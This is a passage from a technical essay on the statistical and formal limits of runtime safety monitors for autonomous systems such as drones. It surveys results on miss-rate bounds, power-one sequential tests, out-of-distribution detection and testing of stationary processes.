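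*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes a monitor that needs no distribution, unlike the previous two methods, which need one because they use statistics. Its world model combines a controller's decisions with equations for continuous motion, and specifies which changes are possible without giving them probabilities. The monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether any run of the model could lead from one to the other. For instance, if a quantity can only grow under the model's equations, a change from 2 to 3 passes and any decrease raises an alarm.

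Mitsch and Platzer derive this check from the model by formal proof. If the system starts in a state that the safety proof covers and every step passes the check, it stays in states the proof covers, and this argument does not involve a miss rate.

Real sensors are inexact, so the theorem assumes that their error never exceeds a known limit. The monitor passes a step if some pair of true values within that limit would fit the model, and the controller must choose actions that are safe for every true value within the limit. This is an exception to Al-Eryani's observation that such guarantees assume a monitor error that is either zero or random. The theorem holds even if an attacker chooses the sensor errors, provided that each error stays within the limit. It does not cover a broken sensor or an attacker that pushes the error past the limit.

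A check on pairs of measurements can also miss slow changes. In one example, an aircraft measures another's speed, which the model treats as constant, with an error of up to 0.1. Two successive measurements can then differ by 0.2 without an alarm. The other aircraft's speed drifts unnoticed for two steps, and the monitor raises an alarm only after a larger jump on the third. In theory, the undetected drift could reach 2.2 over ten steps, although the speed started at only 0.5. Mitsch and Platzer instead track the range of true speeds that fits all the measurements so far, which exposes the drift earlier.

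The fallback is the weaker part of the guarantee. If the controller issues a command that the model does not allow, the monitor can discard it before it takes effect. But if the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only afterwards, from the measurements. Mitsch and Platzer write that such violations "would be recoverable in the model" if the fallback stepped in at the start. Their proof uses the model's equations of motion to work out what happens next. The fallback's guarantee therefore assumes that the physical world follows the model, even though the alarm went off because it did not. Gopinath warns against this dependence.

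This method also could not replace the drone's gust counter. The drone's model allows a strong gust on any step, so it also allows 100 in a row. That is extremely unlikely but not impossible, so a monitor that looked only for impossible changes would never raise the alarm. When a safety proof depends on how often something happens, its monitor has to use statistics.

### Guarantees published in 2026

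More recent work has not removed the condition. Of four guarantees published in 2026, two give no bound on the miss rate, and the other two hold only under specified conditions.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a kind of safety proof that uses a danger score. The proof requires that the score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold and the score starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. A score learned from data may still rise on average in the real world, and the monitor checks for evidence of this.

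The theorems limit how often the monitor raises a false alarm during a run, but not how often it misses a faulty score. Cao and colleagues state that the system may move towards an unsafe state without an alarm, as long as the observations remain consistent with the proof's condition. They do not count this as a failure, because they designed the monitor to test the proof rather than to predict accidents.

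They also let engineers lower the alarm threshold early in a run so that alarms come sooner. The theorem shows how much this raises the limit on false alarms, but not how much it helps. With one of the settings they tested, the limit would rise from 5% to about 14%. The evidence that the monitor prevents harm comes from experiments. When the researchers connected it to a robot policy that acts on images and language, with an intervention after each alarm, unsafe runs became less common.

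Kurečka and colleagues guarantee the speed of detection only relative to other monitors. Their monitor is a mixture of many simpler ones, and they prove that it gathers evidence almost as fast as the best of them. For very low false-alarm rates, it also raises the alarm about as soon as the best one would, provided that the best one gathers evidence at a steady rate. No monitor that used only predicted probabilities could do that where the wind's effects cancelled out, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

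*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes another approach, in which developers certify a failure rate for a specified range of conditions. A monitor triggers a fallback if conditions leave that range, for example in extreme weather, so the guarantee depends on the monitor recognising the change. Certifying the rate inside the range can also take a very large number of trials. The paper gives the example of using Hoeffding's inequality to certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. The inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true one, and in its usual form it would require about 2 × 10^18 independent trials to measure a rate that precisely. A direct calculation would still require about 4.6 billion trials, even if none failed.

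*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) is the most promising of the four because it makes part of the assumption measurable. It divides a machine-learning component's operating conditions into situations, such as a dry day with little wind, uses field data to estimate a failure rate for each, and weights these rates by how often each situation occurs.

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails 1% of the time by day and 5% at night, and 20% of driving is at night. The overall failure rate is 1.8%. If night driving rises to 60%, engineers can recalculate the rate as 3.4% without waiting for new failures. A single pooled estimate would still be 1.8%. Engineers can therefore measure part of the shift between calibration and deployment in Sinha and colleagues' bound by tracking how much driving is at night.

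Estimating a separate failure rate for each situation still assumes that the rate is roughly constant within each one. If an object detector fails more often in low sun and the list of situations omits low sun, the daytime failure rate will change with the seasons. In tests on an object detector for driving, Herd and colleagues found that separate estimates revealed weaknesses that a single rate had hidden. The estimates could reveal weaknesses only in situations the researchers had thought to separate.

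Al-Eryani describes a bound by Kaczmarek that limits the risk of failure over a fixed period, given a monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor. The bound holds only if the errors in deployment resemble those in the measurements, and an attacker who controls the monitor's inputs can make them differ.

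| Source | Guarantee | Stated condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | A run is safe with a chosen probability | Same distribution of conditions in calibration and deployment | New weather, or a new mix of old weather |
| Ruchkin and colleagues | Reported confidence is close to the chance of safety | Runs come from the distribution used for calibration | A change in that distribution |
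| Mitsch and Platzer | The system is safe as long as every step passes | Sensor error stays within a known limit | A faulty sensor; for the fallback, physics outside the model |
| Cao and colleagues | False alarms are rare | The danger score does not rise on average | Nothing, but misses have no bound |
| Kurečka and colleagues | False alarms are rare, and detection is nearly as fast as the best simple monitor's | For speed, some simple monitor gathers evidence steadily | An error that none of the simple monitors can detect |
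| *Bounding the Black Box* | The failure rate is below a certified limit | Conditions stay in the certified range, or the monitor notices that they have left it | An unnoticed departure from the range |
| Herd and colleagues | An estimated failure rate for each situation | The rate is roughly constant within each situation | A relevant condition missing from the list |

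## Why no monitor can bound its miss rate over every possible world

The fourth premise of the relocation argument is that no useful bound on a monitor's miss rate can cover every way the world model could be wrong. A bound that holds for every alternative in a class is a *uniform bound*. If the class contains every possible world, one can prove in a few lines that the only uniform bound is 100%. A useful bound may exist if designers assume more about the world, and statisticians have worked out exactly when it does.

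### A world the monitor is certain to miss

For any monitor that can stay silent, there is a possible record of observations in which harm comes before an alarm. For the drone, the record could be 99 calm steps followed by a gust that throws it into a crowd. The gust counter stays silent because it needs four strong gusts to raise an alarm. In a world that is certain to produce exactly this record, whatever the drone does, the probability of harm without an alarm is 100%. A bound on the miss rate that holds in every world must hold in this one, so it cannot be lower than 100%.

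The only monitor that can bound its miss rate over every possible world is one that always raises the alarm before harm is possible. It would switch every flight to the fallback at the start, so the main controller would never fly.

The same reasoning works for a world with ordinary randomness. Suppose the wind follows the world model exactly for 99 steps and the fatal gust comes on step 100. Until then, the monitor's observations have the same probabilities as if the model were right, so the probability of an alarm is at most the false-alarm rate. For the gust counter, that rate is 1.8%, so the miss rate is at least 98.2%. A designer can lower this minimum only by accepting more false alarms. Neither a cleverer test nor a longer flight would help, because the gust could come later.

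Observations cannot rule out these worlds, however contrived they may seem to an engineer, because in them the observations agree with the model until it is too late. Ruling them out takes an assumption about how the model can be wrong, for example that wind changes gradually or that parts show signs of wear before they break. Such assumptions are often reasonable, since ice builds up on rotors over minutes and most things that go wrong with a machine leave some trace before they hurt anyone.

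Some real failures resemble the contrived ones. A rotor blade with an internal crack may respond normally until it snaps, and a software fault may appear only on a particular date. The argument gives no reason to think such failures are common, but it does show that a proof can exclude them only by assuming they won't occur.

### When conditions never change

Assuming that observations are i.i.d. excludes both of the worlds above, because the distribution at step 100 is then the same as at step 1. For any one alternative, such as a gust rate of 1.1%, a long enough record raises the monitor's power as close to 100% as the designer likes. This is only a *pointwise guarantee*, because the length needed depends on the alternative, whereas a uniform bound needs one length that is enough for all of them.

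Alternatives very close to the null class are hard to detect, so a designer might consider only those at least a fixed total variation distance away. This works for the gust counter, where the 1,000-step count misses the error at most about 30% of the time if the true rate is at least 2%.

With richer observations, requiring alternatives to be a fixed distance from the model is not enough to bound the miss rate. Suppose the drone records wind direction as a number x between 0 and 1, running clockwise from north, and the world model treats all directions as equally likely. For each positive whole number n, let the nth alternative have density 1 + sin(2πnx). The compass then has n bands where wind is more common than the model predicts, separated by n bands where it is rarer. Every alternative is the same large total variation distance from the model, 1/π or about 0.32.

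Now suppose a monitor takes 50 readings and raises the alarm if at least 33 come from the eastern half of the compass. Its false-alarm rate is 1.6%. Its power varies as follows:

| n | Share of wind from the eastern half | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | over 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 5 | 56% | 11% |
| 11 | 53% | 4% |

The monitor is excellent when n is 1, but when n is 2, each half of the compass contains one band of each kind, and its power is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

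A different alarm rule would do better against n = 2, but every rule with a fixed number of readings fails for large n. With a single reading x, the power equals the false-alarm rate plus the average, over the compass, of the rule's alarm probability at x times sin(2πnx). As n grows, the bands become narrower than any detail of the rule, so the positive and negative parts of the sine cancel and the average tends to zero (the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma). With 50 readings, there are 2^50 − 1 such averages, and each tends to zero. The power of every test therefore tends to its false-alarm rate α.

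A monitor can, however, cover a long list of values of n with few readings. It could keep a separate count for each of the first thousand values, and by Hoeffding's inequality, about 220 readings would be enough to keep its false-alarm rate below 1.8% and its miss rate below 0.01%. Covering the first million values would take only about 350 readings, but no number of readings would be enough to cover every value of n.

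### The exact condition for a uniform bound

In a simpler example, the wind always comes from the eastern half of the compass under one alternative and always from the western half under another. Each alternative is at a distance of 0.5 from the model. Suppose a coin toss before the flight decides which of the two applies. A single reading is then equally likely to be any direction, as the model predicts, so the probability of an alarm equals the false-alarm rate. This probability is also the average of the monitor's power against the two alternatives, so its power against at least one of them is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

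A *mixture* is a world in which a lottery like this coin toss picks one law from a class at the start, and that law applies throughout. The *convex hull* of a class is the set of all its mixtures, and the *closed* convex hull also includes their limits. The miss rate under a mixture is an average of the miss rates under its laws, so a bound that holds for every law in a class also holds for every mixture in its hull. The same is true of false alarms and the null class. If the closed hulls of the two classes have a point in common, the worst-case power cannot exceed the false-alarm rate.

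The converse is harder to prove. In 1955 Kraft, crediting Lucien Le Cam, showed that a test's worst-case power can exceed its worst-case false-alarm rate by any amount smaller than the total variation distance between the hulls, but never by more than that distance. The theorem required all the distributions to have densities relative to one common measure. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, note that many ordinary classes fail this requirement, including the class of all distributions on a bounded range with a given mean.

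One of their examples shows that the requirement matters. The null class is a sensor stuck at some unknown value, and the alternative is a sensor whose readings spread evenly over the range. No test can tell these apart perfectly from one reading, because a test's alarm probability under evenly spread readings is its average over all values, and its worst false-alarm rate over stuck values is at least that average. Yet the distance between the hulls is 1, so Kraft's formula would imply that a perfect test exists. Larsson and colleagues removed the requirement by using a broader notion of limit, based on whether every test's alarm probability converges. Under that notion, the hulls in this example touch.

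A second reading changes the answer, because only the stuck sensor repeats itself. The monitor can also detect the alternatives in the compass example if it checks readings in blocks. Ten readings from the same half of the compass have a probability of 1 in 512 under the model but are certain under either alternative. The coin toss happens only once, so the later readings reveal its result.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) turns this into an exact condition for monitors that can run indefinitely. For a block of m readings, the alternatives give one set of probability laws and the null class gives another. A uniform bound exists if and only if the closed convex hulls of these two sets are a positive distance apart for some finite m. In that case, a designer can choose any false-alarm rate α and keep the average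 wait for an alarm below A + B log(1/α), with the same constants A and B for every alternative. If no finite block separates the hulls, the worst-case miss rate stays at 1 − α or higher, however long the monitor runs.

Even a small separation is enough, because a monitor can combine many blocks. Ramdas shows that if the worst-case power exceeds the worst-case false-alarm rate by δ on one block, both error rates are at most exp(−kδ²/8) after k blocks. If δ is 0.1, both rates fall below 1% after about 3,700 blocks.

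The banded winds fail the condition for every block length. Suppose a lottery picks n from the first N whole numbers with equal chances. For m readings, the distance between this mixture and the model is at most

½ √((1.5^m − 1)/N)

With one reading and N = 100, that distance is about 0.035, although each of the 100 alternatives alone is 0.32 away. With 50 readings, N has to be around a trillion to bring the distance down to about 0.013. But for any fixed number of readings, a large enough N makes the distance as small as one likes, so the hulls touch.

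Real instruments have limited resolution. A wind vane that rounds to whole degrees has only 360 possible readings, and a uniform bound on the miss rate does exist for alternatives that stay a fixed distance from the model after rounding. (This leaves open whether errors that never show in the observations can still cause harm.) But when there are many possible readings, the monitor can need an impractically long time to achieve a useful bound. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (Algeri and Khmaladze, 2024) mentions a poker machine with 15 wheels and about 20 pictures on each, which has more than 10^19 combinations.

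If someone rigs such a poker machine so that half of its combinations, chosen by lottery, never appear, its distance from a fair machine is 0.5. As long as no combination has appeared twice, every record is just as likely under this lottery as with a fair machine. In a million spins, the chance of any repeat is about 3 in 100 million, so every test's worst-case chance of detecting the rigging exceeds its false-alarm rate by no more than that. A useful bound on the miss rate that holds for every possible rigging would take billions of spins. A camera image has far more possible values than the machine has combinations, so the same bound would take even more images.

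Designers can shorten the wait by assuming that deviations have a simple shape. In *On consistency of nonparametric tests*, Ermakov (2018) studies how to detect an unknown signal in random noise when the possible signals form a bounded, convex and symmetric set and the test may ignore very weak ones. Uniformly reliable tests exist if and only if the set is relatively compact, which roughly means that finitely many signals can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. A set of signals with a limit on how fast they can vary meets this condition, but a set that includes waves of every frequency does not. Ermakov concludes that a uniform guarantee requires significant prior information about the alternatives, which a monitor's designer would have to supply as a new assumption.

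### Power in only a few directions

Many monitors use a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data fit a model without naming a particular alternative. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that no such test can detect every kind of departure from the model equally well. If each kind of departure is a direction in an infinite-dimensional space, any test's chance of detecting a departure of a given size is nearly the same in all but a finite number of directions. The choice of test fixes those directions in advance.

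Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model can fail in 100 independent directions and that an error shifts one of 100 measurements by three standard deviations. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that checks only the right measurement has an 85% chance of detecting the error (its power), but only a 5% chance of detecting an error in any of the other 99. A test that sums the squares of all 100 measurements has a power of about 16% in every direction, or less than 8% if there are 1,000 directions. Janssen's later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, finds the same flattening in the best attainable power as the number of dimensions grows.

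Algeri and Khmaladze analysed background radiation recorded by the Chandra X-ray telescope, divided into 750 narrow bins with about seven counts in each. An earlier analysis had found strong evidence that the background was not uniform, yet many classical goodness-of-fit statistics failed to detect this. Such statistics usually add up one term per bin, and when data are spread this thinly, no single statistic of that kind can detect every small departure. Algeri and Khmaladze note that a combination of many of them can.

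As Ramdas explains, Janssen's theorem concerns only departures that shrink as the sample grows, in proportion to one over the square root of its size. A departure of fixed size becomes easier to detect with every reading, whatever its direction. But a monitor gets a limited number of readings before it is too late to recover, and at any such limit some departures are small enough for the theorem to apply. The monitor's designers have to decide which of these matter most.

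### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The same limit applies in machine learning to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing inputs unlike the training data, such as the camera images in rain and darkness that Sinha and colleagues used. The detector learns from familiar inputs only, and then has to label each new input as familiar or unfamiliar. Unlike the drone's monitor, it has no stated world model to test.

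In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when one algorithm can approach the lowest possible error at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a class. If the class contains all pairs, no algorithm can, partly because the two kinds of input may overlap. Even without overlap, the task remains impossible for detectors of limited complexity (finite VC dimension) that can accept infinitely many different inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work universally. They also prove that the task is possible under narrower conditions, for example when there are only finitely many possible inputs and the available detectors include almost every way of sorting them.

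Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They separate uniform learning, where a fixed number of training examples is enough for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, from non-uniform learning, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the number needed depends on the pair. Even non-uniform learning is impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be of either kind. If 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 16% for some pair, while a detector that accepted every input would be wrong 20% of the time.

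With further assumptions, the results improve:

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs span a region of limited, known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one kind changes gradually, within known limits | Possible | Possible under the same size limit |
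| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible, even with the size limit |

When inputs are well separated, meaning every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one, the detector accepts a new input only if it lies within that distance of some training example. It therefore never misses an unfamiliar input, even with a single training example, and more examples only reduce false alarms. Without a limit on the size of the familiar region, no fixed number of examples is sure to cover most of it, so uniform learning fails.

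That is a miss rate of zero, but only because the designer has assumed the separation. If a light fog changes an image by less than the chosen distance, the detector accepts the foggy image. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like this separation. That is plausible, but a good benchmark score cannot establish that the next unfamiliar input will have them too.

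*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for doubt. It studied four image classifiers and a common detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. When the researchers kept only the features that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar set, a standard measure of detection rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one classifier, the features that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection of two others, images of textures and of wildlife, significantly worse. As with Janssen's directions, the best choice of features depends on the alternative, and Li and colleagues could make it only because they had the unfamiliar images in advance.

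## Tests that eventually reject every wrong model

An obvious response to these results is to keep the monitor running. No fixed number of readings is enough to detect every banded wind, but each has a definite pattern that would show up in a long enough record. If one monitor could eventually detect every way the model can be wrong, its designer would no longer need a list of errors.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c*, prove that such monitors exist for i.i.d. data and any weakly compact null class. For any α, the designer can build one test that has probability at most α of ever raising a false alarm and that raises the alarm with probability one under every law outside the null class. Statisticians call this a *power-one* test. The alarm may come arbitrarily late, so the test can still have a high miss rate when the alarm has to come before an accident.

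### What weak compactness requires

Two laws are close in the weak sense if every bounded measurement that varies continuously with the reading has nearly the same average under both. A class of laws is weakly compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that approaches, in this sense, a law in the class.

A class can fail to be compact because it excludes its boundary. With i.i.d. gusts, the drone's null class contains all rates from 0 to 1%, including both endpoints, so it is compact. If the safety proof covered only rates strictly below 1%, the sequence 0.9%, 0.99%, 0.999%, ... would approach a law outside the class. No test could then reliably reject a rate of exactly 1%, because laws inside the class come arbitrarily close to it. Ram and Ramdas show that in such a case the probability of an alarm never exceeds α, however long the monitor runs.

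A class can also fail because it puts no bound on some quantity. A model that allows a constant wind of any speed includes winds of 10, 20, 30 metres per second and so on, and the laws for these winds do not converge to any law. Setting a maximum speed fixes this.

A designer who uses a set of laws as the world model can often meet this requirement. For example, the class of all laws for a reading between 0 and 1 whose mean is at most a set value is compact. Ram and Ramdas also extend the theorem to some classes that are not compact, including all laws within a given total variation distance of a nominal one.

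### How the test works

Ram and Ramdas build the test in four steps:

1. Take one alternative Q. Compactness guarantees a gap between Q and the null class. The measure of the gap is relative entropy, the average evidence (in log odds) that one reading from Q supplies against a null law. The designer draws a ball around Q, small enough that every law inside it has a gap of at least some positive number r.
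2. Repeat this for every alternative. There are uncountably many, but a countable selection of the balls still covers them all, so the designer can number the balls 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. After n readings, the *empirical distribution* is the share of readings that took each value. Under any null law, the probability that it lies in ball j is at most e^(−nr), where r is the gap for that ball. The designer ignores ball j until a step so late that these probabilities, added over all later steps, come to at most α/2^j.
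4. From that step on, raise the alarm if the empirical distribution is in ball j.

The false-alarm rates α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on add up to α, so the whole test's false-alarm rate is at most α. If the true law is Q, the empirical distribution approaches Q and eventually stays in a ball that contains Q, which sets off the alarm.

For the drone, one ball might cover gust rates between 3% and 7%, which makes the gap r about 0.013. With α at 1.8%, the test can start using this ball after about 690 steps if it is first in the numbering, and after about 1,690 if it is twentieth. If the true rate is 5%, the observed share will almost certainly be inside the ball by then. A ball around 1.1% has to be much smaller to exclude 1%. If it covers 1.05% to 1.15%, the test can't use it for about 1.3 million steps, even if it is numbered first.

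The budgets can also make a large difference. For the banded winds, the designer can again keep a separate count for each number of bands n, but now for every n at once. The following numbers of readings keep the total false-alarm rate at 1.8% and the miss rate for each n at 0.01%:

| Number of bands n | Budget α/2^n | Budget proportional to 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 4,300 | 260 |
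| 1,000,000 | 3.4 million | 370 |

With the second choice of budgets, covering every n takes very few extra readings, so the extra readings are not a good reason to dismiss universal tests. But the number of readings needed still grows without limit as n does. The budgets also work like a guess about which errors are likely, since errors with smaller budgets take longer to detect. A bad guess delays the alarm but does not affect the false-alarm rate.

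### The exact condition and the expected wait

Compactness is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the model says that a sensor reads 0 half the time and otherwise shows a fixed value 1/n, for some unknown positive integer n, but the sensor in fact always reads 0. The null class contains laws arbitrarily close to this alternative in the weak sense, so no ball can separate it from them. A test can still detect the fault, because the probability that the first six readings are all 0 is only 1.6% under every null law, while the broken sensor is certain to produce them.

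Ramdas found that a power-one test for i.i.d. data exists if and only if there is a countable list of events such that every alternative makes at least one of them more probable than any null law can. Each event must concern a finite number of readings, as "six zeros in a row" does. The difference in probability can be tiny, because the monitor can combine many blocks of readings.

The list is necessary because, for any power-one test, the events "alarm by step 1", "alarm by step 2" and so on form such a list. Each event has probability at most α under every null law. Under any alternative, the probabilities rise towards one, so at some step they exceed α.

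When the condition holds, the designer can build the test so that the expected number of readings before an alarm is at most

A_Q + B_Q log(1/α)

for each alternative Q. The logarithm makes false alarms cheap to reduce: cutting α from 1% to 0.01% adds only about 4.6 B_Q to this limit. But both constants depend on Q. For readings between 0 and 1 whose mean is too high, B_Q grows roughly as one over the square of the excess, so halving the excess makes it about four times as large. A_Q also includes a penalty for an event with a small weight in the test. A designer can work out both constants for any Q they name, but the world does not reveal which Q applies.

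Ramdas extends the result to a world that follows the model at first and then changes once, as when ice forms on the drone's rotors. Readings must be i.i.d. before the change and i.i.d. under another law afterwards. The designer chooses a number γ, and the probability of a false alarm within n steps is at most n/γ. This limit grows with the length of the run, whereas the earlier limit was fixed even for an unlimited run. On a flight of 1,000 steps, a limit of 1.8% requires γ to be about 56,000. Under the same condition as before, the expected delay after the change is at most a constant plus another constant times log γ, and both constants again depend on the unknown law.

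### An alarm that arrives with the accident

One of Ramdas's examples shows that an eventual alarm can be worth little. As with the stuck sensor, the model assumes that an outcome never varies but doesn't specify its value. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a reading differs from the one before. It never raises a false alarm, and with probability one it eventually detects any law under which the outcome varies.

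Now suppose the outcome of each step is "normal" except with probability 1 in 10,000. The expected wait for the alarm is about 10,000 steps. If the rare outcome is a harmless jolt, an engineer can then investigate and repair the model. If it is the crash, the alarm cannot come in time, because it coincides with any crash after the first step. The probability of a crash is about 9.5% within 1,000 steps and about 63% within 10,000.

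No other monitor could do better with the same readings, because until the rare outcome happens, they are identical to readings from a world in which the outcome never varies. A test can therefore have a power of one, meaning that it eventually rejects every wrong model, and still have a miss rate of 100%, meaning that it never raises an alarm before the rare outcome happens.

### What is left of the relocation argument

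For i.i.d. data, universal tests remove the need to think of errors beforehand. The relocation argument's fourth premise still holds, however, because it concerns a single bound that covers all errors, and universal tests give only a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each error separately.

If errors must be detected by a deadline, this guarantee again covers only a list of errors. Suppose harm is impossible in the first T steps, so that an alarm by step T is in time. By Markov's inequality, the probability that detection takes longer than T is at most the expected detection time divided by T. The list therefore consists of all laws with an expected detection time below T/100, which the test fails to detect in time with probability at most 1%. The errors left out include laws that take too long to detect and every world that is not i.i.d. This list is still better than one an engineer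 would write by hand, because it contains large errors that nobody has imagined.

As the banded winds showed, no test has a common deadline for all alternatives. Andrew Barron's *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests* (1989) shows how finely a test of a single law can distinguish readings and still have a common deadline. Suppose the designer divides the possible readings into cells and considers only model errors that shift at least a fixed amount of probability between cells. Tests whose error rates fall exponentially, within the same bound for all these model errors, exist if and only if the effective number of cells grows at most in proportion to the number of readings. For the wind vane, ten times as many readings allow about ten times as many compass sectors. The test still cannot detect a model error that only shifts probability within sectors.

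Ermakov (2020), in *On uniform consistency of nonparametric tests I*, studies several standard tests, including chi-squared tests, when departures from the model shrink as data accumulate. Every such departure that these tests can detect contains a fairly smooth component, which accounts for almost all of the test's power. A designer who relies on one of these tests to detect dangerous errors by a deadline is in effect assuming that those errors have a substantial smooth part. That is often plausible for errors in modeling wind, but there is no reason to expect it of a software fault that occurs for one input value in a million.

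### When the list cannot be countable

Even with i.i.d. data and no deadline, a universal test does not always exist. Ramdas gives an example based on a theorem by Lalley and Nobel. A law on the numbers between 0 and 1 is *singular* if all its probability lies on a set of total length zero, which may consist of a few isolated points or infinitely many scattered ones. No universal test exists if the model allows at most half of the probability to be singular, with the rest having an ordinary density, and the alternatives are all the wholly singular laws.

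A monitor can easily detect any one of these alternatives if its designer knows the set of length zero on which that alternative lies. Each reading falls in the set with probability at most one half under the model and with certainty under the alternative, so six readings in the set are enough for a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. But no single monitor detects every alternative. Each test needs its own set, and no countable list of events covers all the alternatives. Ramdas derives this from Lalley and Nobel's theorem that no procedure can eventually distinguish all laws with a density from all singular laws.

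This problem matters more in theory than in engineering practice, because it depends on infinitely precise readings and real instruments round. Ramdas proves that when the possible readings are countable, if each alternative has a power-one test, then a single power-one test works for all of them. The drone's wind vane has 360 possible readings, so it avoids the problem.

### Worlds with memory

Independence is a much more serious restriction, because gusts come in clusters and the drone's own actions affect what it meets next. A weaker assumption is that the world is *stationary* and *ergodic*. It is stationary if the probability of any pattern is the same at all times. It is ergodic if, in a single long run, the fraction of time each pattern occurs approaches its probability.

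*A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2009) establishes which null classes a test can tell apart from all other stationary ergodic processes when there are finitely many possible readings. The test's false-alarm rate must be at most α at every sample size, and under any process outside the null class it may give the wrong verdict only finitely many times. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic processes, one of which is drawn at random at the start. Such a test exists if and only if, for every process that is a limit of processes in the null class, this draw picks only members of the null class.

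Many useful models meet this criterion, including a single fully specified law and the set of all processes in which the next reading depends on at most the last k readings. The set of all hidden Markov models with at most k states, which generate readings from a hidden condition that changes at random, also meets it. In both sets, k has to be fixed beforehand. A model that includes every process with finite memory, however long, fails because such processes come arbitrarily close to every stationary process.

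Ryabko's test compares the frequency of every finite pattern in the record with its probability under the model. A monitor that counted patterns this way would eventually detect the landing gusts that the gust counter missed, even without information about landings. If the five landing steps in every 100 are consecutive, two strong gusts in a row occur at 0.16% of positions, compared with 0.01% if gusts are independent.

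The false-alarm guarantee here applies to each sample size separately, not to a whole run. For a single ergodic law, the designer can extend it to a whole run by dividing the false-alarm budget α into parts α/2^j, for j = 1, 2, and so on. For each j, the designer finds a step after which, under the model, the pattern frequencies stay within 1/j of their probabilities forever, except with probability α/2^j. The monitor raises the alarm if the frequencies leave that range after that step. Under any other ergodic law, some frequencies converge to different values, so the monitor eventually raises the alarm for some j.

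But the wait can be far longer than for independent readings. A region's weather might alternate between a calm regime with a 1% gust rate and a stormy one with 5%, each lasting a million steps on average. This process is stationary and ergodic. A flight of 100,000 steps that begins in the calm regime has about a 90% chance of ending before any storm, and its record then looks exactly as the model predicts. If a storm does come, it can't be predicted from the record. Because regimes can be arbitrarily long, no formula like the one Ramdas gives for i.i.d. data can cover all ergodic worlds with known constants.

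*Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability* (Yao, 2026) uses slowly switching processes to construct two families of stationary ergodic processes. Some test has an error probability that tends to zero under every process in either family, but no test is certain to eventually stop making mistakes under all of them. The families are artificial, and Yao makes no claim about more regular ones. They do show that when readings depend on each other, a monitor's error probability can tend to zero without any guarantee that its mistakes will end.

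With i.i.d. pairs of readings, one from each source, Ramdas's condition gives a universal test of whether the two sources have the same distribution. But for stationary ergodic data, *Uniform hypothesis testing for finite-valued stationary processes* (2011) reports that no consistent test can decide whether the same process generated two samples, even in the weakest asymptotic sense. This limits a monitor whose world model is a simulator that engineers can run but whose distribution they cannot write down. Comparing flight data with simulator output is a two-sample problem, and without further assumptions no comparison is sure to find every difference.

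*Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) notes that the space of stationary processes is compact when there are finitely many possible readings, but not in the corresponding setting for real-valued readings, so part of the theory does not carry over. It also notes that the test's output may be arbitrary if the true process satisfies neither hypothesis. A drone whose motors wear out over the flight is not stationary, so these theorems do not apply to it.

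### Monitoring the i.i.d. assumption

A designer could add a monitor for the i.i.d. assumption itself. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) describes a method that, like the alarm of Sinha and colleagues, uses conformal prediction. It ranks each new observation by how strange it looks among those seen so far, breaking ties at random. If the data are i.i.d., the ranks are independent and evenly spread, whatever the underlying distribution. A run of high ranks is therefore evidence that the data are no longer i.i.d.

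Vovk illustrates the idea with a set of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. An image counts as strange if it lies closer to a digit with a different label than to one with the same label. A standard test on these strangeness scores gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10^−11, so the images are clearly not i.i.d. in the order they appear. A more sophisticated measure of distance lowers the p-value to 7.5 × 10^−16. A system trained on such data would be relying on the i.i.d. assumption despite this evidence against it.

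The method limits false alarms automatically, but Vovk stresses that its ability to detect a violation is not guaranteed and depends on the quality of the machine-learning algorithm behind the scores. As with the gust counter, the designer knows the false-alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on the world. Even a better algorithm could not detect every violation, because any monitor that can stay silent is certain to miss some world, and that world is not i.i.d. unless its readings never vary.

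### A test that contains every computable test

One universal test requires neither independence nor stationarity. In *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966), the logician Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every test a computer program could carry out. He then proved that a single test contains all the others.

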